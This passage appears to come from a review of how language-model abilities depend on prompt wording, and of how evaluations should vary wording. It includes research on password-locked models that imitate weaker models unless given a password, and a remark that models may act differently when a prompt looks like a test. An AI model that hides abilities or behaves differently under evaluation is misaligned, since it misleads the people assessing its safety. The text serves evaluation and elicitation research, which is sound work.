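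The proof assumes that "wife of" is the opposite of "husband of". A real model has to learn this from other text, which may be one reason why it reversed only half of the facts. The result also conflicts less with Coda-Forno and colleagues than it appears to, because "The name of Alice is Alice" does require the model to produce "Alice", though not from Bob's name.

Other researchers have made bigger changes to the data or the model. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which doubles the number of tokens. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) suggest that the curse arises because models represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it up with others. They report that a different model design avoids the curse without specially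 prepared data.

The curse also weakens when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues wrote articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model did better than chance on reversed facts, possibly because it could infer the answer from other facts. For example, if it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it may guess from the wings that an eagle is a bird. Putting the articles in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them helped a little with rephrased facts and much more with reversed ones.

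### Abilities locked behind a password

In these experiments, the dependence on particular text was a side effect of training. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such a dependence on purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Someone who tested such a model without knowing the password would conclude that it was weak.

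The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A small amount of further training on good answers was usually enough. For tasks with long answers, a single example often restored most of the performance, while the multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Training on one type of problem also restored performance on others. Recovery worked less well when good examples weren't available, and the models never fully recovered their ability to explain mistakes in code.

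One example can't teach a model to program, so the further training must have uncovered the ability rather than taught it again. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, and the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, so they can't have got the extra ability from those answers.

In a password-locked model, $e$ is close to zero without the password, and further training can show whether the model has really lost the ability. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend entirely on a few tokens while the ability remains. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

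The password controlled whether a model used a general skill, and a few examples could change that. By contrast, fine-tuning Allen-Zhu and Li's model on questions about 50,000 people didn't help it answer questions about the rest. The biographies were separate facts, each tied to its own text, so learning to retrieve one did little for the others. So when further training fails to bring out an ability, the model may still contain the relevant information in a form it can't use.

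Greenblatt and colleagues propose that a model "possesses" a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. A password is clearly reasonable by this definition, since it contains nothing about programming or mathematics.

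### Trigger phrases and reasoning modes

Ordinary models have milder versions of a password. One is the chat template, a set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply begins. An instruction-tuned model was trained on requests with these markers, so a request without them is less familiar. As the tokenization experiments suggested, a clear boundary probably matters more than the exact markers. Unlike a password-locked model, a chat model wasn't trained to do badly when the markers are missing.

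The best-known trigger is the phrase "Let's think step by step". Kojima (2022) reports in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding it before the answer significantly improved large models' scores on tests of arithmetic, logic and symbol manipulation, without worked examples. The same phrase worked for very different problems and contained no information about any of them. The models must therefore already have been able to work through the steps, but they often didn't unless the prompt suggested it.

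There is also a theoretical reason to think such phrases mostly bring out existing abilities. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied what text placed before a question can change inside a model. In each layer, the model divides its attention among the tokens it has read. Suppose it gives 60% to one word of a question and 40% to another. If an added phrase attracts half the attention, the two words get 30% and 20%, still a ratio of three to two. The phrase has changed the layer's output but not the relative weight of the words in the question.

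Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prompt can call up or combine skills a model already has, but can't enable a task that needs new patterns of attention. The argument about ratios is exact only within a layer, because a shifted output can change where later layers attend. They also show that one could build a model in which a single artificial token selects any rule for turning one token into another, so the limit applies to models as training leaves them, not to every possible model.

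With enough examples in the prompt, the wording of the instruction hardly matters. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) replaced instructions with random words and tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros. As the number of examples rose towards 100, the models did about as well with random words as with real instructions. The instruction's influence shrinks because it stays the same length while the examples keep adding evidence about the task. Accuracy still fell when the test items differed statistically from the examples, especially with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

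Reasoning models have made the step-by-step phrase largely unnecessary, because they learn to write out their reasoning whether or not the prompt asks for it. For this reason, de Wynter left models such as o3-mini out of the experiments. The Brittlebench and law school results also suggest that asking for reasoning now adds little to multiple-choice scores, although those were already high.

Reasoning itself still matters, since GPT-5 did worse on the law school test without it. Many recent models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, and in some open models this setting works by adding a marker to the prompt. The setting often replaces the phrase that was once needed to trigger reasoning, and it is easier to control and report.

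### Training on more wordings

If narrow training data ties knowledge to its wording, more varied data should help. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting important texts in several ways before training, and suggest that a small model can do this. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse the training facts and work out what followed from them. Fine-tuning on these additions improved answers to rephrased and reversed questions, and often worked better than putting the original facts in the prompt. This method takes more computation during training, but prompts can stay short.

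Rewriting large collections of text is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaces random tokens in the text the model reads but still trains it to predict the original next token. The model therefore sees a slightly different version of a sentence each time and can't rely on every word being there. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) instead disturbs the model's internal activity to imitate the effect of paraphrases. It learns how to do this from real paraphrases, but only of other documents. Those paraphrases keep the answer at the end of the sentence, so they offer no obvious help with reversal.

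### Penalties for inconsistent answers

Another approach is to penalise a model during training when its answers to equivalent prompts differ. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) explains that the penalty can apply to the model's output or to its internal activity. The paper adds two new versions of the penalty, one of which compares how the model distributes its attention. The method needs pairs of equivalent prompts but no correct answers, so it is easy to apply to unlabelled data.

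The lack of correct answers is also its main weakness. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. Let $p$ be its probabilities for "yes" and "no" under the original question, and $q$ its probabilities under a paraphrase. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, the training minimises

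$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[D(p \,\|\, q) + D(q \,\|\, p)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% under one wording and 60% under the other, the first term is about 0.27. It falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal. But it is also zero for a model that gives "yes" the same high probability for every question about every image, so training on this term alone can make a model consistent but useless. The second term prevents this by penalising wrong answers, which requires training data with correct answers.

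The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between consistency and the original training objective. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent in general, describes the same trade-off. Under its proposal, a model's answers should agree across paraphrases and also when one answer logically follows from another.

A penalty for inconsistent answers can also make existing faults more stable. If a model answers a question wrongly in seven wordings out of ten, the easiest way to make its answers agree may be to change the three correct ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises a related concern about unwanted behaviour in general, and describes when consistency training amplifies a model's existing tendencies. The method is therefore safest when the model already answers correctly in most wordings.

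Some methods use correct answers in training. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which proposes training without them, describes an earlier two-stage method that uses them. The model first learns from paraphrased instructions that share the same correct answer. It then generates several replies to each prompt and learns to prefer those that are correct and properly formatted. This rewards the model for being right under every wording, which is closer to what users want, but someone has to supply the answers and the model has to generate many replies.

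A model that learns consistency from examples may not stay consistent on new cases. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge whether a scenario breaks any of several rules, and whose verdicts can contradict one another. The researchers first tried fine-tuning on consistent examples, which were hard to produce because the models contradicted themselves so often. The trained models still did poorly on scenarios outside the training data, and the researchers switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency. The contradictions came from asking about several rules, not from paraphrasing, but a model trained on a fixed set of paraphrases could likewise do poorly on new ones.

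## How evaluations should vary the wording

Evaluators have to decide how many wordings to test and how to combine the results. Many benchmarks use a single instruction for each task. In the earlier notation, their scores estimate the average of $s(t, w)$ over tasks $t$ for one fixed wording $w$. Adding questions makes this estimate more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would do with another wording.

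Suppose an evaluator writes ten equivalent instructions and tests a model with each on 100 questions. The scores are 62, 64, 66, 66, 68, 70, 70, 71, 73 and 90%, with a mean of 70%. An evaluator who picked one of these wordings at random would typically miss the mean by about 7 points, the standard deviation of the ten scores. If the wording that scored 62% really is a poor one, testing it on 10,000 questions would still give a score of about 62%.

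### Average, worst and best scores

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the right way to summarize a model's scores across wordings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The average suits a developer describing a new model's performance in general use, but it represents the typical user only if people use the tested wordings about equally often. The maximum suits someone building an application with a fixed instruction, who can choose the wording that works best. It is also the figure to use when deciding whether a model can do a task at all, because one suitable prompt is enough to show that it can. The minimum matters when users choose their own words and a failure would be serious.

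These summaries can differ widely for the same model. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 open models on LMentry, a set of simple language tasks, with an average of 240 checked instructions per task. On a task about rhymes, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest maximum of all the models, 74%, but their averages were only 17% and 15%. On a task that asked for a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. All of these models are from 2023 or earlier and have at most 15 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

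Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the maximum by a penalty for the gap between the maximum and the average:

$$\text{combined} = \text{max} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

In the example above, this gives $0.90 \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.72$. A model that scored 72% with all ten wordings would also get 0.72. The combined score may help someone choose a model for many applications, but it hides the difference between a model with one very good wording and a model that the wording doesn't affect.

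Model rankings also depend on the choice of wording. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma or a line break. MMLU scores varied by as much as 23% in either direction, and the choice of character could put any of the models first. The models became more robust when the prompt stated which separator it used.

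### Why the best score needs fresh questions

The 90% in the example is the highest of ten measurements, so luck probably contributed to it. Suppose every wording had a true success rate of 70%, and the evaluator tested each one on its own random set of 100 questions. Each score would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100}$, or about 4.6 points. The highest of ten scores would typically be about 77%, and the highest of 240 about 82%, even though all the wordings were equally good. Using the same questions for every wording reduces this inflation, but the highest-scoring wording may then suit those questions in particular.

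Luck alone would almost never raise a score from 70% to 90% on 100 questions, so the best wording in the example probably has some advantage. To measure it, the evaluator should keep the wording and test it on new questions. If the model gets 85% of 100 new questions right, the standard error is under 4 points, and the wording is clearly better than average. If it gets 72%, most of the advantage depended on the first set of questions, and 90% is not a fair estimate of what the model can do. Mizrahi and colleagues likewise advise developers to check their chosen instruction on new examples.

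Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, show how much data a search for the best prompt can require. DOVE is a public dataset of more than 250 million answers from open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its creators took 100 questions from each of 78 sets of multiple-choice questions and varied five features of the prompt:

- the phrasing of the instruction (13 versions)
- the labels of the options, such as letters or Roman numerals (6)
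- the separator between the options (7)
- the order of the options (6)
- whether the prompt included worked examples (2).

Together these give $13 \times 6 \times 7 \times 6 \times 2 = 6{,}552$ versions of each question. Habba and colleagues then simulated evaluators who had only some of the answers. Picking the prompt with the highest observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. With less data, choosing the best version of each feature separately, averaging over the other four, worked better. This is probably because each average draws on many more answers than the score of a single complete prompt.

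DOVE also shows why the best and worst scores need careful interpretation. The OLMo model's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Some versions of the prompt always put the correct option first, so a strong preference for one position could produce both extremes even if the model didn't know the answers. In that case, neither score would measure ability.

### The worst wording of each question

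An evaluator can calculate a worst score in two ways. The first takes the model's lowest accuracy with any single wording across the whole test. The second takes the model's worst result on each question and averages these. Suppose a test has two questions, each worded in two ways. The model gets only the first question right with the first wording, and only the second question right with the second wording. Its accuracy is 50% with either wording, so the first method gives 50%. But it gets each question wrong in one of the wordings, so the second method gives zero. Averaging the best result on each question would give 100%.

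Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, used the second method, because users rephrase whole requests rather than choose an instruction for an entire test. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark, which people then checked and corrected. A version of GPT-4 compared each model's replies with its own, and a score of 50% means the two were equally good. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2% on the original requests and 29.2% averaged over all eleven wordings. It averaged 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best.

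These extremes depend on how many wordings the researchers tried. With five wordings, the worst score would have been 14.0% and the best 47.6%. A worst score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of wordings tried, and the true worst case could be lower.

Random variation can also widen the gap. Suppose each reply either wins or loses, and the model has a 30% chance of winning whatever the wording. In eleven attempts, it would win at least once 98% of the time and almost never win all eleven. The best score would be about 98% and the worst about 0%, even though the wording had no effect. The judge in this experiment gave probabilities rather than wins and losses, so chance would have had a weaker effect. The right comparison would still be with eleven replies to the original request.

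Evaluators can't easily predict which wording will be the worst. Only 2% of the worst wordings were the same for all three Llama-2 models. Cao and colleagues also asked models to choose between the best and worst wordings of a request. Llama-2-70B-chat chose the one that worked better for it 58.9% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 51.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar the wording is to the model, didn't reliably predict performance either.

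One remedy was to average the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings at each step, producing a single reply. This raised Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score from 9.4% to 31.4%. Some of that rise was automatic, because every wording now led to the same reply, so a fairer comparison is with the earlier average of 29.2%. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the combined reply scored 17.3%, well below the earlier average of 24.0%. Combining wordings makes a model more consistent, but it takes several times as much computation and may make the replies worse.

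### Estimating the spread from a few runs

Testing many wordings in full is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval, which tests each prompt template on only some of the questions and predicts the other results. The predictions come from a statistical model that researchers also use for school examinations. In its simplest form, the probability that template $i$ leads to a correct answer to question $j$ is

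$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the template and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the question. If $\theta_i = 1$, the probability is 73% for a question with $\beta_j = 0$ and 27% for a harder one with $\beta_j = 2$. With a weaker template, for which $\theta_i = 0$, the probabilities are 50% and 12%.

The method first spreads the available runs evenly over templates and questions. It then finds the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ that best fit the observed answers, and uses them to predict the missing answers. Suppose that one template has answers to 20 of 100 questions, 14 of them correct. Its observed score is 70%, but those questions may have been easy. If the statistical model predicts an average of 60% on the other 80 questions, the estimated score is $(14 + 80 \times 0.60)/100$, or 62%.

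The estimated scores of all the templates form a distribution. Polo and colleagues suggest using its median for typical performance, its 5% quantile (the score that 95% of templates exceed) for users with little experience of writing prompts, and its 95% quantile for experts. Testing 100 templates on all of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU would take 1.4 million answers. PromptEval estimated these quantiles accurately with about 28,000 answers, as many as two ordinary evaluations take, although other cases may need as many as four evaluations take.

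However, the extremes are harder to estimate than the median. The formula also assumes that a template which works better on one question works better on all of them. That may be a reasonable simplification for layouts, but it could easily be false for a token-bound ability, since a particular word might help with only some questions. More elaborate versions of PromptEval predict a template's quality from features such as its line breaks, so they may also underrate an unusual wording that works exceptionally well. It is therefore safer to use PromptEval to estimate typical performance and to test the most promising wordings in full.

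Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. Averaged over all 57 subjects, scores differed fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, most models scored around 10 points higher on average with their best template than with their worst. Some effects of wording apparently cancel out in a large, mixed test, so a stable overall score doesn't show that each ability is stable.

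### Testing whether one ability is token-bound

Average and extreme scores show how much the wording matters, but not why. Finding the cause takes a more controlled experiment. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's ability to plan how to stack blocks depends on the word "block". The test could go as follows:

1. Write a dozen or more equivalent versions of the problems, including some that avoid the suspect word, for instance by using "crate". People who didn't write them should check that the answer and the necessary information are the same. In Mizrahi and colleagues' study, annotators rejected about 10% of the instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for LMentry and 16% of those for a harder benchmark. The faulty instructions hardly affected rankings by average or maximum score, but a single one can determine the minimum.
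2. Run the original version repeatedly to measure random variation. If 8% of the results change when the model sees the same prompt again, and 9% change when "crate" replaces "block", the new word has made almost no difference. Repeated runs also give an estimate of each prompt's difficulty for the model, which *Beyond the Singular* (2025) relates to statistical models like the one in PromptEval. McNemar's test can then show whether accuracy has shifted in one direction.
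3. Change one component at a time: the tokenization (if the model allows it), the layout, the instruction, the key terms or the worked examples. If the version with "crate" also has a new layout, the evaluator can't tell which change caused a drop. Combinations come afterwards, because two harmless changes may do harm together.
4. Grade the answers for their meaning, and read some of the failures. The grader's own instruction should stay fixed. When Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 different instructions for judging replies, the ranking of four models changed with 36% of them.
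5. Try to bring out the ability with the wordings that failed. The evaluator can ask for step-by-step reasoning, add worked examples and sample more replies. If the model's weights are available, a little further training on the failed vocabulary is a stronger test. The final measurement should use new problems.

The table shows how to read the most informative results.

| Result | Reading it supports |
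|---|---|
| New wordings change results no more than repeated runs do | The ability is task-bound over the range of wordings tested |
| Scores vary, but wordings with different vocabulary reach the same high level | Graded version |
| Success falls to guessing without certain words, and repeated attempts don't help | Lexical version |
| Success falls to guessing when the same text has different tokens | Literal version |
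| The model succeeds only with the original names and numbers | Memory of a familiar problem |
| The drop disappears when a grader looks at the meaning of the answers | An effect of the scoring rule |
| Every wording fails, but a few training examples restore the ability on new problems | An ability that the prompts failed to elicit |
| Every wording fails, even after serious attempts at elicitation and training | The model probably lacks the ability |

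Real results may fall between these patterns. If "crate" lowers the score from 80% to 60% and step-by-step reasoning brings it back to 78%, the graded version fits best. If reasoning doesn't help, the model may still have some ability with the new word but be worse at understanding it, which would mean the wording affects $a$ as well as $e$.

An ability can also depend on background knowledge rather than on a word. Replacing "block" with a made-up term prevents the model from using what it knows about solid objects, even if the prompt states all the rules. Crates behave much like blocks, so "crate" is a fairer substitute. The made-up term belongs in a separate condition that tests whether the model can plan from the rules alone.

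### When a failure is supposed to show safety

Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as writing software for a cyberattack. A developer may want to treat a low score as evidence that the model is safe to release. That conclusion requires much stronger evidence than a normal benchmark does, because a model that fails under a few wordings may still be able to do the task.

In the example with ten wordings, suppose that a score of 80% would count as dangerous. Only one wording reaches it. An evaluator who tried three of the ten at random would miss that wording 70% of the time and might conclude that the model was safe. More generally, if a share $q$ of all suitable wordings brings out an ability, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen ones all fail is

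$$(1 - q)^n$$

If $q = 5\%$ of wordings elicit the ability, ten wordings all fail about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 to bring that chance below 5%. This calculation assumes that wordings are drawn at random, but someone who wants to misuse a model can keep searching until one works.

The evaluator should search too. This normally requires correct answers to compare the results with, but Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, found a way to choose a good template without them. They preferred templates for which the model was confident about each question but didn't give the same answer to all of them. In formal terms, they maximised the mutual information between the question and the answer:

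$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before the question is known, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. The mutual information is one bit if a model confidently answers "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, and zero if it always answers "yes". With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing among 20 templates this way gave on average 90% of the possible improvement from the mean accuracy to the best. The method was less reliable for smaller models, and it could choose a poor template if a model is confidently wrong.

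Rare successes matter as well. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from replies the model was unlikely to produce. Repeated trials showed that the model could do the tasks, although it usually didn't. A single run per prompt could have missed this ability.

Testing more wordings can't rule out every hidden ability. The experiments with password-locked models showed that a little further training can uncover abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so evaluators who can train a model should try this before concluding that it lacks an ability. Evaluators' prompts may also share a feature that nobody thought to vary, such as the neat format of an exam question. A model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test would then give the same misleading result every time, so some prompts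 should imitate real users' requests.

The questions in DOVE that a model got wrong in every version show how much a negative result can establish. Habba and colleagues suggest treating such questions as inherently hard for the model. Their experiments make it unlikely that a different layout would have helped, but they included only 13 phrasings of the instruction and no further training. Constant failure on a multiple-choice question suggests that the model consistently prefers a wrong answer or that the answer key is wrong, because a model that didn't know the answer and guessed would sometimes be right.

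### Official guidance in 2026

Governments have begun to write guidance on how to run such tests. In a July 2026 guide to automated evaluations, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators run experiments on capability elicitation while planning an evaluation, before they write the code and run the full test. This order makes sense because the choice of prompts and tools affects what a low score can show.

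The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a document on benchmark evaluations of language models, AI 800-2, and asked for public comments by 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices in this area are "only beginning to emerge". The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out, so developers can still report a score from a single prompt.

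In a related NIST publication, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend analysing results with generalised linear mixed models, which are regression models that can treat the questions in a test as a sample from a larger set. These models estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. Keller and colleagues illustrate the approach with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and report that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Evaluators who test several wordings could include wording as a source of variation, which would extend the variance split used in Brittlebench.

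### Whether the test measures the ability

A score can stay the same across wordings and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. With the help of 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues examined it in 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching was the only scoring method in 40.7% of the benchmarks, so a correct answer in a different format can be marked wrong.

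These figures depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. For most papers, one reviewer answered the detailed questions, and agreement was only moderate when two reviewers assessed the same paper. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which concern wording. They advise benchmark developers to include variations of the same question, which exams for people rarely include, and to test separately whether a model can follow the required answer format. They apply their advice to GSM8K, which they consider generally valid for school mathematics, but recommend adding reworded questions, keeping some questions secret and analysing the errors. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of general logical reasoning.

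Evaluators can also check validity by comparing different tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give related scores (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). By these criteria, two mathematics tests worded differently should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a reading test that shares its format. If the scores follow the format more closely than the subject, the benchmark mainly measures how well models handle that format.

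Rewording alone can't reveal every problem. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score may not predict how well it would do with larger ones. Paraphrasing the questions wouldn't reveal this, because the numbers would stay the same.
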